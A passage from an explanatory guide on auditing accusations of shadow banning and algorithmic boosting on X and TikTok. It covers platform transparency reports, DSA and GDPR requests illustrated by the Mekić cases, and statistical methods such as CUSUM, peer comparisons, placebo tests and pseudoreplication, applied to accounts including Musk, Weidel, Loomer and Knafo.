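A label in this file is X's own admission that a restriction existed, which is stronger evidence than any search from outside. It also names the effect, so the owner knows where the post lost readers, but it does not show how many views were lost. Two posts out of 383 could hardly explain a collapse in reach over the whole month, unless one of them would otherwise have drawn a large share of the month's views. The label's name also suggests that mistakes are common, because a "high recall" detector catches most of what it looks for, and engineers often accept more false alarms to achieve that.

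X has extended the report twice. The September extension, which Hutchinson reported, covers legal limits on whole accounts as well as on posts. Since 30 October the report has also identified which posts received a label, but only if fewer than 5% of the account's posts that month received that label. The report would now identify the developer's two posts. The owner of an account with 40 labelled posts out of 383, about 10%, would see only the total.

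The 5% rule also excludes people who post little. One labelled post out of 20 is exactly 5%, so an owner who publishes 20 posts a month or fewer cannot learn from the report which posts X labelled. Before the October change, Roboin Blog speculated that X was withholding such details to prevent abuse. The rule probably makes it harder for spammers to find out which posts got past the filter, but it also withholds details from ordinary users with many wrongly labelled posts.

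The report is also slow, because it does not show a restriction until the following month. X produced the July file on 8 August, so someone whose reach fell on 1 July would have waited more than five weeks for an explanation.

An empty report means that X recorded no label of the kinds the tool covers. It does not rule out a low ranking score, a multiplier applied without a label, or an audience that has lost interest. According to onyxdigital, X's published code can demote a reply without a label. One part of the code scores replies and normally adds a label when the score is zero. If the author has a grey badge, which marks government bodies and officials, or a high internal reputation score, the code skips the label but still stores the zero.

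Such an author's reply would rank lower while the report stayed empty. This matters for accusations about politicians, because many of them are likely to have the badge. However, the blogger had not seen a report himself, and he points out that only X knows how often this happens. His finding concerns replies, not ordinary posts in the main feed.

Outsiders can check the report only in part. X told users that it provides the file on a "best-effort basis" and that the code producing it is public. That code shows which labels the tool can list, but not whether X runs the same code or whether the database behind it is complete. X also left out the prompts, the written instructions for the AI models that judge replies, to make the system harder to game. Social Media Today reports that X's Keith Coleman suggested users give the code and their own account data to an AI chatbot to find out what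 affects their posts. A chatbot can help explain the labels in the data but cannot supply any that are missing.

An account owner can make a modest check by searching for a post that X lists as hidden from search results. A fuller check requires X's internal records, which regulators and researchers with legal rights to data can demand. In the EU, an owner can also request the underlying records and compare them with what X reported.

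### Demanding reasons under the Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on the duties of online platforms, requires a platform to give the user a "clear and specific" explanation when it restricts the visibility of a post because the content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. The explanation must state what the platform did, for how long and in which territory, which facts and which law or rule it relied on, whether it used automated means, and how the user can appeal. Leerssen notes that the platform must send this explanation unprompted, and that the law makes only narrow exceptions, such as for misleading commercial content.

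Users who have received nothing should write to the platform's contact point, which Article 12 requires it to provide. The letter should give the account name, the date, the posts and the results of the search test, and ask for each item on the Article 17 list.

A proper statement of reasons is strong evidence that the platform acted, and it may show whether software or a complaint triggered the action. A reply that there is no restriction, or no reply at all, is weak evidence that the platform did nothing. Article 17 does not cover a post that ranks low merely because the model expects few reactions to it, so an honest platform may have no reasons to give. The right to a statement of reasons also depends on where the user is. The blogger onyxdigital found no South African equivalent.

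In 2023 the Dutch legal scholar Danny Mekić, who had more than 20,000 followers on X, tried to get such an explanation. That October he criticised a European proposal to fight child sexual abuse by scanning people's private chats. He told Leiden University (2025), where he was a PhD candidate, that other users soon wrote that they couldn't find him. He emailed X on 13 October. Two days later X sent a standard reply saying that a specialist would review his request and might get back to him "in select cases". According to Mekić, X's automated form showed no restriction on his account.

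X's lawyers confirmed in January 2024 that his account had been restricted. An automated system for detecting child sexual exploitation had flagged his post about the proposal, and X had restricted the whole account. A further review found that the post broke no rule, and X lifted the restriction. About two weeks before it limited his visibility in search, X had previewed its notices for users whose accounts were restricted.

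The Court of Amsterdam (2024) recorded X's admission that it had stopped suggesting a user's account when people tried to mention him, and had stopped showing his posts in search results and in the feeds of people who didn't follow him. The search test could have found the first two restrictions but not the one on feeds, which may have lost him the most readers.

Mekić represented himself in the European Small Claims Procedure, which is open to claims of up to €5,000. He asked for $1.87, the share of his $9.68 monthly subscription fee for the roughly six days of the restriction. X objected that he had kept the main functions of the service, and that Article 17 covers restrictions on specific posts, not on an account. The judge answered that reducing the visibility of the whole account also reduces the visibility of each post. X also argued that its size made individual explanations disproportionate.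 The judge rejected this because the DSA places additional duties on large platforms.

On 5 July 2024 the court declared that X had breached its contract with Mekić and awarded him the $1.87 and €162.43 in costs. It gave X two weeks to provide a proper contact point or face a penalty of €100 a day, up to €100,000. In its reasoning, the court also found that X had breached Article 17. But it refused to declare this formally or to order X to write a new statement of reasons, because by then Mekić knew why X had restricted him and he had claimed no harm from the breach. X complained at the hearing that this procedure allows no appeal.

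The case proves that X restricted the account without announcing it, which is a shadow ban in the sense used here. It does not prove that anyone at X wanted to silence a critic. X said an automatic filter had misread a post about child abuse legislation, and nothing in the judgment contradicts this. The court did not need to measure how much reach he lost, and did not try to.

Mekić also asked the Dutch consumer regulator, the ACM, to act against X. The ACM turned him down in March 2025, partly because his civil case was already running, according to two members of the Dutch parliament. A user who goes to court first may therefore find a regulator less willing to help.

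### Requesting the account's data

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to the personal data that a company holds about them, whether or not the company thinks it has restricted them. The company may answer a general request only in general terms, so it is more useful to ask for every label on the account and its posts, with dates and effects, any reputation scores, the moderation history, and an explanation of any automated decisions. Mekić asked X for his data in October 2023, found its November reply inadequate, and brought a second case alongside the one about reasons.

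He won that case on 4 July 2024, a day before the other ruling. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the court ordered X to explain the automated decision behind the shadow ban and to give him information about his reputation scores, his labels and his records in Guano, an internal system that logs moderation actions on an account. The court gave X a month to comply, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay after that. X supplied some information in August and appealed.

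X handed over the notes from Guano with large parts blacked out, arguing that the full text would reveal trade secrets about its moderation, spam filters and advertising. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the judges at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the unredacted notes and weighed X's objections section by section. They ruled mostly against X on 14 April 2026.

X could not explain why showing Mekić the labels for adult content would help him get around its systems. The advertising labels gave only a level of reliability and did not reveal how the system worked. The spam labels were few and partly out of date. X could withhold the names of employees. It could also withhold the exact times of automated actions, because bots could learn from them how quickly its defences respond, but it still had to give the day of each action.

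The ruling makes a data request a more useful check than it was in 2023. Dated labels let an account owner see whether reach fell when a label appeared or a week earlier. If a label appears in the data but not in the Under the Hood report for the same month, the report is incomplete. A request still takes considerable effort, as Mekić needed two and a half years and a court of appeal ruling to get this far.

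It is also unclear how far the ruling will help others. Van Bruggen (2026), the Dutch state secretary for justice, gave the government's view in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*. She told parliament that X had to comply at once and that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances. She also described the ruling as an application of existing law to the facts of one case, and left enforcement to the parties.

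If the company returns no labels, the owner still has to trust that it searched all its systems. The judges in Mekić's case could determine what the redactions covered only because they had the originals. Even a complete answer covers only one account, so it cannot show that X singled that account out. It also would not include a change X made to the ranking weights for everybody.

Legal claims can win more than Mekić's $1.87. Leerssen mentions Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, who won €27,279 from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for wrongful and undisclosed limits on his visibility. His case predated the DSA and relied on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

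## Reading one account's views and likes over time

Reporters without access to X's internal records can still see the view counts on an account's posts. Most public accusations of boosting or silencing rest on a chart showing these counts staying level for months, then jumping or collapsing soon after some event. Well-chosen comparison accounts can help narrow down the causes, but the platform is rarely the only thing that changed on that date.

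### Collecting the posts

Before looking at any numbers, the auditor should write down the accusation, the suspected date and the measure of reach. Anyone who looks first will be tempted to pick the date that gives the biggest drop. The auditor then collects every post from at least three months on each side of that date and records its time, its type (text, link, video or reply), the number of views, likes, reposts and replies, and whether a much larger account reposted it.

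View counts are running totals, so a post's age matters. If the auditor reads all the counts on 1 June, a post from January has had five months to collect views and a post from 30 May has had two days. The chart will then show a false decline among the newest posts. The auditor can avoid this by reading every post at the same age, say 72 hours after publication, but only for posts published after the audit starts. For posts published earlier, the simplest remedy is to leave out those from the last week or two before the counts were read.

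A few viral posts can dominate an average. In an invented example, an account publishes seven posts in each of two weeks. The first week's posts get 8,000, 9,000, 10,000, 10,000, 11,000, 12,000 and 14,000 views. The second week's get 8,000, 9,000, 9,000, 10,000, 11,000, 13,000 and 640,000. One post raises the mean from about 10,600 to 100,000. The median, the middle value when the posts are ranked by views, stays at 10,000 because the other six posts got about as many views as those in the first week.

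Taking logarithms of the counts before averaging them has a similar effect. In base 10, 10,000 views becomes 4 and 640,000 becomes about 5.8, so the viral post no longer dominates the average. A doubling also adds the same amount to the log whether it starts from 10,000 views or a million, which helps when comparing accounts of different sizes.

The median can miss a real restriction, however. If a platform stops recommending an account to people who don't follow it, ordinary posts may keep their usual views and only the hits disappear. The auditor should therefore report the total as well as the median. A fall in both suggests that something affected all the posts, while a fall in the total alone suggests that the account has lost its occasional hits, which can also happen by chance.

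### Finding the date of a break

A structural break is a date when the level or trend of a series changes abruptly. If the auditor splits the series at the suspected date, the two halves will nearly always differ somewhat. A stricter test is to have a procedure search the whole series for the most likely break date, then check whether that date is close to the suspected one.

One such procedure is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It subtracts the overall average from each day's figure and keeps a running total of the differences. These are eight invented days, in thousands of views, with an average of 15:

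| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 10 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 20 |
| Minus the average | −5 | −3 | −6 | −4 | +4 | +6 | +3 | +5 |
| Running total | −5 | −8 | −14 | −18 | −14 | −8 | −5 | 0 |

The running total is furthest from zero on day 4, so the break falls between days 4 and 5.

CUSUM returns a date even when the series is pure noise. To find out whether a total of −18 is unusual, the auditor can shuffle the days at random a thousand times and count how often the running total gets at least that far from zero. Neighbouring days resemble each other, so shuffling whole weeks is safer when the series is long. CUSUM also reports a break near the middle of a steady rise. Fitting trend lines instead of levels avoids this.

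Alice Weidel leads the AfD, a German far-right party. On 20 December 2024, Musk wrote that only the AfD could save Germany, and Grabowicz's *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) linked a spike in reactions to her posts to that endorsement. In *Do Alice Weidel and the AfD benefit from Musk's attention on X?* (2025), researchers at HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, tested whether two trend lines fit the view counts on her posts better than one, and estimated the date of the break from the data. The break came on 16 December, four days before the endorsement, on the day Chancellor Olaf Scholz lost a confidence vote in parliament. Her posts averaged almost 140,000 views before the break and almost 790,000 after it.

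The rise appears to have begun before the endorsement, so the political crisis probably started it. The search may have missed the true date by a few days, though, because views vary so much from post to post. Musk then added to the rise. He first reposted Weidel on 28 December, and that post reached 15 million views. Another got 24 million around the time of their public conversation on 9 January. Posts like these can account for much of the later average, since one post with 24 million views raises the mean of 50 posts by 480,000.

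The researchers also tracked how quickly the counts on the same posts grew over 36 hours. Weidel's views spiked only on posts that Musk reposted, shortly after he did so, and four other German politicians had no similar jumps. Her views also rose much more than her reposts, which suggests that a few accounts with huge followings were passing her posts on. The researchers found no comparable break for other AfD accounts, and nothing unusual for Weidel on other platforms. They saw no evidence that X had adjusted its algorithm for her, though they could not rule out subtler changes. DFRLab's *The Musk Effect* (2025) similarly attributed the AfD's gains mainly to Musk's own following.

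### Comparing the account with its peers

A break in one account's views may be a break in everybody's, so the auditor measures how much more the account changed than similar accounts did:

relative change = (account's views after ÷ account's views before) ÷ (peers' views after ÷ peers' views before) − 1

Suppose an account goes from 200,000 to 500,000 views a day while its peers go from 100,000 to 150,000. The account's views grew by a factor of 2.5 and its peers' by 1.5, so the relative change is 2.5 ÷ 1.5 − 1, or about 0.67, a rise of 67%. If the account had grown like its peers, it would have 300,000 views a day, so it has 200,000 more than expected.

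Many researchers subtract instead of dividing, a method called difference-in-differences. Here it gives (500,000 − 200,000) − (150,000 − 100,000), or 250,000 extra views. Subtraction assumes that without special treatment every account would have gained the same number of views, while division assumes the same percentage gain. Division is usually more sensible when accounts differ in size. In a busy month, an account with ten times its peers' audience would likely gain about ten times as many views as they do, and subtraction would count most of that gain as special treatment.

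The result depends on the assumption that the account's views would have risen and fallen with those of its peers. The auditor can check this in part by plotting views for all the accounts over the months before the break. If they rose and fell together, the comparison is reasonable. If the account was already pulling away from the others, the formula will count the continuing trend as an effect of the event. Even accounts that moved together beforehand might not have stayed together, because the event itself may have affected one of them more than the others.

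Comparing an account with users in general gives weaker evidence than comparing it with close peers. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) found that reactions to contentious accounts rose after Musk bought the company in October 2022, more than they did for ordinary users. But the takeover may have encouraged those accounts' supporters in particular to react more, and the study concludes that it could not separate such effects from any boost by the algorithm.

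### Placebo tests

Even a rise of 67% may be common among accounts of this kind. To check, the auditor can run a placebo test, which means repeating the whole calculation where the suspected treatment did not happen and seeing how often the result is just as big.

The first version uses other accounts. The auditor takes 40 comparison accounts, treats each as the suspect and computes its relative change on the same date. If 3 of the 40 have jumps at least as large as the suspected account's, the permutation p-value is (3 + 1) ÷ (40 + 1), or about 0.10. The 1 added to each number counts the suspected account itself. If that account were no different from the others, it would rank in the top four of the 41 about one time in ten. The 0.10 is not the probability that the platform did nothing. Researchers usually require 0.05 or less, which here would allow only one comparison account to match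 or exceed the jump (2 ÷ 41 = 0.049). With fewer than 19 comparison accounts, no result can reach 0.05.

The p-value is also valid only if the auditor chose the account for some reason other than its sudden change in views. Reporters usually hear about an account because its views have collapsed, so it was bound to look extreme. Among thousands of accounts, at least one is almost certain to have a month like that.

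The second version keeps the account and changes the date. The auditor pretends that the event happened at the start of each of, say, 24 earlier weeks and repeats the comparison. If six of those weeks show a jump as large as the real one, the account's views and likes often swing that much without the event. The 24 results count as fewer than 24 independent tests, because comparisons for neighbouring weeks share most of their data. Placebo dates are most informative when some of them fall on big news days, since ordinary weeks don't show how the account's views and likes respond to a shock.

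### Musk's account after 13 July 2024

Graham and Andrejevic (2024) examined posts from 1 January to 25 October 2024 to see whether X had boosted its owner, Elon Musk, before the American presidential election. They ran CUSUM on engagement with Musk's account and found a break on 13 July, the day he endorsed Donald Trump. They then compared him with other prominent political accounts, including Bernie Sanders, Kamala Harris, Tucker Carlson and Donald Trump Jr. The last column of this table shows the results of applying the formula above to their figures.

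| | Musk | Comparison accounts | Musk relative to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | +52% |
| Reposts | +238% | +152% | +34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | +24% |

Graham and Andrejevic thought the increase for Musk's posts was particularly large in reposts and likes, but relative to the comparison accounts, it was largest in views. That fits the suspicion that the platform boosted his posts slightly better, because the platform controls views more directly than reactions. It also fits a surge of curiosity among people who don't usually react to his posts.

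According to *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024), the researchers measured Musk's extra gain by subtracting the other accounts' gain in views from his. Before the break, Musk's posts averaged about 4.43 million more views than the other accounts' posts, and afterwards his average rose by about 6.4 million more than theirs. Together with the percentage increases, these figures imply averages before the break of roughly 4.8 million views for Musk and 350,000 for the others. If both had grown by 57%, Musk's posts would have gained 2.7 million views and the others' 0.2 million, so subtraction would have credited him with 2.5 million extra views even though he grew at the same rate as the others. Musk's 52% rise relative to the others is a fairer measure, and it is still substantial.

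The date is a bigger difficulty, because Musk endorsed Trump shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. CJR's *The Trump assassination attempt, ‘BlueAnon,’ and the X factor* (2024) compares the effect of such news on social media to a grenade thrown into a beehive. The comparison accounts control for the shooting's effect on political accounts in general, but not for its effect on Musk in particular. He became a declared supporter of one candidate that day, then gave more than $100 million to the campaign effort and posted a stream of messages for it. Nothing comparable happened to Sanders and Carlson, who had been in partisan politics all along.

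Pixel Envy's blog post *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* points out that the paper never mentions the assassination attempt, though the researchers' later summary does. It also criticizes the paper for comparing five Democratic politicians with five Republican accounts that belonged to commentators and Trump's son. With ten accounts as placebos, the p-value could not fall below 1 ÷ 11, or about 0.09, even if Musk's account had shown a larger effect than all of them.

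The second part of the study compared the five Republican accounts with the five Democratic ones, using 56,184 posts. Views, reposts and likes all shifted on 14 July, which the researchers took to indicate a platform-wide change. But a shooting that everybody was discussing would have the same effect. After that date, Republican accounts gained about 952,300 more views than Democratic ones, but the parties did not differ significantly in reposts.

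A more convincing test would look for earlier days when news drew attention to Musk and measure how far his views rose and how fast they fell back. A jump that outlasted the news by months would be stronger evidence of a boost, but even that would be hard to interpret here because the campaign continued after the data ended. Outsiders also couldn't check the code for a matching change, because X had published no update to it since July 2023. X did not answer a request for comment on the research.

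There is good evidence that Musk's reach rose by more than that of the accounts chosen for comparison, but only weak evidence that ranking caused the difference. Platformer reported in 2023 that Musk had his own posts boosted, which makes it reasonable to suspect ranking, but that report concerns an earlier episode. Joe Bak-Coleman, an outside researcher whom Iyer quotes, thought the data too limited to tell an intentional boost from "a quirk of a warped algorithm".

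### Three critics who lost their views

In April 2025 Stuart Thompson of the New York Times charted the average daily views of three right-wing X accounts whose owners had quarrelled with Elon Musk in December 2024 over visas for skilled foreign workers. The Independent reported the figures in *How Laura Loomer and other far-right users saw their X engagements plummet*. Daily views for Loomer, an activist with more than a million followers, fell from over 200,000 in late December to around 50,000 in early January, then rose to nearly 300,000 in February. Views for the commentator Anastasia Maria Loupis fell from over 200,000 to the low tens of thousands, and those for Owen Shroyer, a host on the conspiracy site Infowars, fell from hundreds of thousands to the low tens of thousands.

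Falls of 75% or more in a few weeks are large, but late December is a poor baseline because the visa quarrel was then drawing attention to these accounts. If Loomer normally got 100,000 views a day, she lost half her reach, not three quarters. The three accounts are also a selected group. Suppose that 60 large accounts attacked Musk over the visas and that, in any month, one large account in 20 loses three quarters of its views for ordinary reasons. About three of the 60 would then lose that much by chance, and those three would be the ones complaining. Tracking every prominent critic in the quarrel, along with similar accounts that stayed out of it, would show whether the critics lost views unusually often.

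If the falls were more than chance, they have at least four possible causes, and each should leave different traces.

According to The New Republic's *Elon Musk's Critics on X Face the Consequences*, X took away Loupis's paid check mark and the other two accounts' access to Premium, the paid subscription. If the subscription increased reach, reach should have fallen on the day it ended and recovered on the day it returned. Loomer regained Premium, but the Times found no obvious connection between her access and her reach. Efstratiou and colleagues found no effect of paid verification on exposure in the ranked feed, though their data are from February 2023 and X may have given it more weight since.

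Blocks and mutes are a second possible explanation. Musk wrote that an account's reach would fall if large accounts blocked or muted it, and his own account, with 219 million followers, was the largest. A block by Musk could therefore cut a critic's reach through a rule that applied to everyone, without any employee touching the account. Many of his admirers may have blocked the three as well. Blocks don't carry over to a person's new account, which would explain why Loupis reached more people from a new account with fewer followers. They explain Loomer's quick recovery less well, unless the people whose blocks had reduced her reach soon lifted them.

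Loomer's recovery fits better with the explanation that she had lost reposts and replies. Musk told his followers to ignore her during the quarrel, and her views rose again as he resumed responding to her posts. Efstratiou and colleagues found that interaction with Musk went with more exposure than any other factor they measured, about four more users per 1,000 in the ranked feed. Weidel's case shows how much one repost from him can add. An auditor could remove every post that Musk had reposted or answered and recompute the medians. The missing attention explains the fall if the remaining posts held steady, but something else contributed if they dropped too.

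The remaining possibility is a direct penalty, such as a visibility label or a score multiplier. This should cause a sudden drop across all posts, whatever their subject, that lasts until someone lifts the penalty. Loupis's old account fits this pattern, since she said she had gone four weeks without a viral post after having five to ten a day. But the same thing would happen if large accounts stopped reposting her, and her new account may have benefited from the publicity about her dispute. A request for account data like Mekić's would show whether a label existed and when it began.

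The Times figures are not enough to tell which of these causes is right, and the cause may differ among the three accounts. FlowingData (2025), a site on data graphics, remarked that the drops appeared related to Musk's activities but that their direct cause was hard to establish. Futurism mentioned the possibility that people had lost interest in the posts. That alone seems unlikely for Loomer, whose audience came back within weeks, but it could partly explain the other two drops. Shroyer suspected that someone was manipulating reach out of bias but did not directly blame Musk.

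### Sarah Knafo's videos

Sarah Knafo, a member of the European Parliament for the French far-right party Reconquête, ran for mayor of Paris in March 2026. La Grande Conversation's *Sarah Knafo et Elon Musk* (2026) reports the results of two studies published by Institut Arago, a French outlet, that compared her videos on X with those of Rachida Dati, the candidate of the conservative party Les Républicains. At the start, both candidates had between 220,000 and 240,000 followers, and Dati had about 10% more than Knafo. In January, Knafo's 54 videos got almost 17 million views and Dati's 12 videos got 1.4 million. Adjusted for follower count, Knafo's videos averaged three times as many views as Dati's. In February, Knafo's videos averaged 202,585 views, nearly ten times Dati's average of 20,984.

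Arago's January totals work out at about 315,000 views per video for Knafo and 117,000 for Dati. From January to February, Knafo's average fell by about 36% and Dati's by 82%. Arago concluded that X had boosted Knafo even more in February, but the ratio between the two averages grew because Dati's fell much further, which X's treatment of Knafo alone does not explain.

A few very popular videos also raise the averages. Five of Knafo's January videos passed a million views, and the most viewed, filmed outside a metro station on 8 January, reached 4.7 million. Together the five had at least 8.9 million views, more than half her total. Her other 49 videos averaged at most about 165,000 views, or 1.4 times Dati's average with her best videos included. Median views for both candidates would show how large the gap is between their typical videos.

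Knafo's campaign attributes the videos' views to their quality and the reactions they draw. Arago replies that the most-viewed videos drew unusually few reactions for their number of views. The metro video had an engagement rate (reactions divided by views) of 0.31%, well below Knafo's average. A February clip of her biting into a baguette got 1.8 million views, 30 times as many as a January video of her making bread, although the January video did better on almost every measure of engagement. La Grande Conversation infers that the algorithm was working against its declared logic.

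Engagement rates fall, however, when a post travels beyond the author's followers. Suppose a platform shows a video to 50,000 followers and 4% of them react, giving 2,000 reactions. It then shows the video to 950,000 strangers, of whom 0.3% react, adding 2,850. The video now has 4,850 reactions from a million views, a rate of about 0.5%. On any platform that recommends posts to strangers, the most widely seen videos will usually have the lowest rates, even if the platform favours no one. Views are also the denominator of the rate, so a higher view count lowers the rate for any given number of reactions.

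La Grande Conversation also points out that a comment counts about as much as fifty likes in X's ranking, but X applies those weights to predicted reactions, which the public counts do not show. The counts also don't show who lingered on a post, such as someone who watches a whole video about crime in the metro without pressing anything.

Arago's best evidence is a pair of videos from 12 and 13 January. The first shows an 85-year-old woman describing an assault, and the second is a clip of a campaign rally. They had 365 and 369 comments, 1,600 and 1,700 reposts, and 8,500 likes each, but the woman's video got 100,000 views and the rally clip got a million. If the clip's extra 900,000 viewers were strangers who reacted at the invented rate of 0.3%, they supplied about 2,700 of its roughly 10,600 reactions. The first 100,000 viewers then supplied about 7,900, a rate of 7.9%, compared with 10.5%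 for the woman's video. Two videos can easily differ by that much. The 54 videos also form 1,431 possible pairs, so an auditor who searches for near-equal reactions and very different views will probably find some.

Several things could explain why X showed the rally clip to so many more people. Paid promotion would add many views but few reactions, because people seldom react to advertisements. The DSA requires large platforms to keep a public archive of their advertisements, so an auditor could search X's archive for the clip. A repost by an account with millions of followers would add one to the repost count and perhaps hundreds of thousands to the views, as it did for Weidel. Knafo may have had such help from the press. Off Investigation's *Sarah Knafo, la pistonnée de l'oligarchie médiatique* (2026) presents her as a favourite of France's media owners. An employee may also have picked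 the clip by hand, and the totals would look the same in all three cases.

Hourly readings could separate some of these causes. After a repost by a large account, views should jump within minutes, and the list of accounts that reposted the video would show which one it was. A steady climb from the first hour, with no such repost and no entry in the advertising archive, would be more suspicious, though ordinary recommendation can produce the same pattern.

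The news also favoured Knafo. Seneweb's *Sarah Knafo, Eric Zemmour's partner, enters the race for mayor of Paris* (2026) reports that she announced her candidacy on TF1 television on 7 January, the day before her most-viewed video. In February, Le Bonbon described how she was mocked for saying the Paris region's transit pass cost €52. Shortly before the vote, Rueckert's *The Far-Right 32-Year-Old Trying to Conquer Paris* (2026) called her media-savvy and surging in the race.

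Arago's TikTok comparison tests whether Knafo does well on X simply because she is better at video. In January and February she got 11.9 video views per follower on TikTok, and Dati got 14.8. If talent explained the gap on X, it should have helped her on TikTok too. This is the most useful part of the study, but it tests only talent that works on every audience. X users in France may like Knafo more than TikTok users do, in which case the same videos would do better on X without any boost from the platform. Views per follower is also a less reliable measure on TikTok, where follower counts matter less. TikTok may not be a neutral comparison either, since the campaign group People vs Big Tech reported a tilt towards the far right on both platforms. If TikTok did favour Knafo, her true disadvantage against Dati there was larger than the measured gap, and talent is a less likely explanation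 for her lead on X.

Dati is also the only comparison account, so a placebo test isn't possible. Knafo was the sixth candidate to enter the race, and adding the other four as comparisons would lower the smallest possible p-value from 1 in 2 to 1 in 6. Candidates in Lyon and Marseille, or other members of the European Parliament with about 200,000 followers, could serve as further comparisons. The auditor would check how often one of these accounts gets ten times the views of a rival with a similar following, and how often that happens to people Musk has no reason to like.

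Arago estimated that Knafo's extra views in January were worth about €44,000. She got 17 million views, roughly 11 million more than her 54 videos would have got at Dati's average, and Arago priced those 11 million at €4 per thousand, the cost of advertising to a Parisian audience. The estimate therefore assumes that every view above Dati's level came from X favouring Knafo. An undeclared gift of such views from X could breach French campaign finance law if X had made it deliberately.

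## Comparing groups of accounts

Many accusations concern a whole side of a dispute. Some creators believe that TikTok hides pro-Palestinian videos, for example, and supporters of both major American parties have complained about their reach on X. An auditor can collect far more data about a group than about a single account, but this may not make the accusation easier to test, because much of the data may be repeated observations of the same few accounts.

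### One dataset, two answers

In 2026, Ibrahim and Girmay tested whether TikTok gave one side less reach on three topics: raids by the immigration agency ICE, President Trump, and Israel and Palestine. They searched Google for prominent voices on each side, sorted them by number of followers, and picked 67 accounts so that both sides had small, medium and large ones. The accounts had between about 2,500 and 22 million followers. They fixed the list before collecting any data, so they could not pick accounts whose view counts already showed a gap.

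From 3 to 28 April 2026, their software read the public counters on each account's recent videos once an hour, producing 556,946 readings of 2,753 videos. Three AI language models then classified the videos by vote, and 940 concerned one of the three topics. Because large accounts usually get more views, the researchers measured reach as views per thousand followers.

The researchers first compared all the hourly readings from one side with all those from the other, as if each reading were a separate piece of evidence. On Israel and Palestine, pro-Israel accounts had more reach, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴⁷. The researchers then reduced each account to a single number, the median of the highest reach achieved by each of its videos. This left 13 pro-Israel accounts and 12 pro-Palestinian ones to compare, and the gap disappeared.

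| Israel and Palestine, counted by | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly reading | 0.24 or less | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ |
| Video | 0.24 | 0.0004 |
| Account | 0.06 | 0.81 |

The effect size here is Cliff's delta. The auditor pairs every account on one side with every account on the other, which gives 13 × 12 = 156 pairs. The effect is the share of pairs in which the first side's account has more reach, minus the share in which the second side's does. An effect of 0.06 means that the pro-Israel account had more reach in about 83 pairs and the pro-Palestinian account in about 73. At 0.5, one side's account would have more reach in three quarters of the pairs, and at 1, in all of them.

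The unit of analysis is what an auditor counts as one independent observation. Suppose an auditor measures one pro-Israel and one pro-Palestinian account 600 times each, and the first scores higher every time. A test that treats the 1,200 measurements as independent will give a tiny p-value. That is strong evidence that these two accounts differ, as almost any two accounts would, but almost no evidence about the two sides. To compare the sides, the auditor needs to measure more accounts from each.

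### How much is a repeated reading worth?

Statisticians call the mistake of counting repeated readings as independent ones pseudoreplication. The design effect measures its size:

design effect = 1 + (readings per video − 1) × correlation

The correlation is the share of the variation in the readings that comes from differences between videos rather than from hourly changes within a video. If it were 0, every reading would be new evidence and the design effect would be 1. If it were 1, all the readings of a video would be identical, so 184 of them would give no more information than one.

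Ibrahim and Girmay had 173,050 readings of the 940 videos on the three topics, or about 184 per video, and the correlation was 0.98:

1 + (184 − 1) × 0.98 ≈ 180

173,050 ÷ 180 ≈ 960

So 180 readings carried about as much information as one independent reading, and all 173,050 carried about as much as 960. A gap measured in standard errors (the typical size of a chance error) grows with the square root of the number of observations, so counting 180 times too many multiplies the gap by about 13. A gap of one standard error, which chance produces about one time in three, then looks like a gap of 13, which chance would practically never produce.

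Even 960 is too many, because videos by the same author also resemble each other. The account-level comparison on Israel and Palestine used 406 videos from 25 accounts, about 16 each. If the correlation between one account's videos were 0.5 (an invented figure), the design effect would be 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5, and the 406 videos would carry as much information as about 48 independent ones. The formula also assumes that accounts post about equally often, but one account in the study supplied 164 videos, more than half of its side's total on that topic. A comparison that counts every video equally therefore mostly compares the other side with that one author.

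### Shuffling the labels

An auditor can check how often a test gives false alarms by running it on data with no real effect. Ibrahim and Girmay randomly reassigned the two sides' labels among their accounts 3,000 times, which removed any real link between an account's politics and its reach. A sound test should then find a significant gap about 5% of the time. The account-level test found one about 4% of the time, while the test on pooled hourly readings found one 95% of the time.

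Two random groups of a dozen accounts nearly always differ somewhat in reach, if only because one happens to include a very popular author. With tens of thousands of readings, the pooled test finds any such difference statistically significant. A significant result with the real labels is therefore almost no evidence that the platform treated the groups differently, since random labels would probably have produced one too. Anyone with the data behind such a claim can repeat the check with a short script.

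Researchers do not always choose their unit of analysis in advance, and the choice can affect the result. Ibrahim and Girmay ran 24 defensible versions of their analysis, varying the unit, the outcome and the language of the videos. Nineteen gave a significant result, some favouring one side and some the other. All the versions that used hourly readings as the unit gave significant results, compared with half of those that used accounts.

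### Confounders

A confounder is something that differs along with the suspected cause and could produce the same result. Using the right unit doesn't remove confounders. The two sides on Israel and Palestine differed in at least three ways besides their politics.

The pro-Palestinian accounts were larger, with a median of 274,000 followers against 75,000. Dividing views by followers overcorrects for size if views grow more slowly than followers, and among these accounts views hardly rose with followers. If an account with 3.6 times as many followers gets the same number of views, its views per thousand followers are only 28% of the smaller account's, even on a platform that treats the two identically.

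The pro-Israel videos were also older when the software first read them, with a median age of 128 hours, compared with less than an hour for the pro-Palestinian videos. Older videos have had more time to collect views, so pooled readings made the pro-Israel side look more successful. The account-level comparison still showed no significant gap when it was repeated using only videos first read within a day of posting.

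Language was the hardest difference to account for. The pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic and the pro-Israel ones rarely did, so a gap between the sides could come from a difference in their audiences. Among English videos, the effect was −0.21, a small lead for the pro-Palestinian accounts that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). But if TikTok showed Arabic videos to fewer people because they were in Arabic, looking only at English videos would hide the treatment that the accounts complain about.

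### What a null result leaves open

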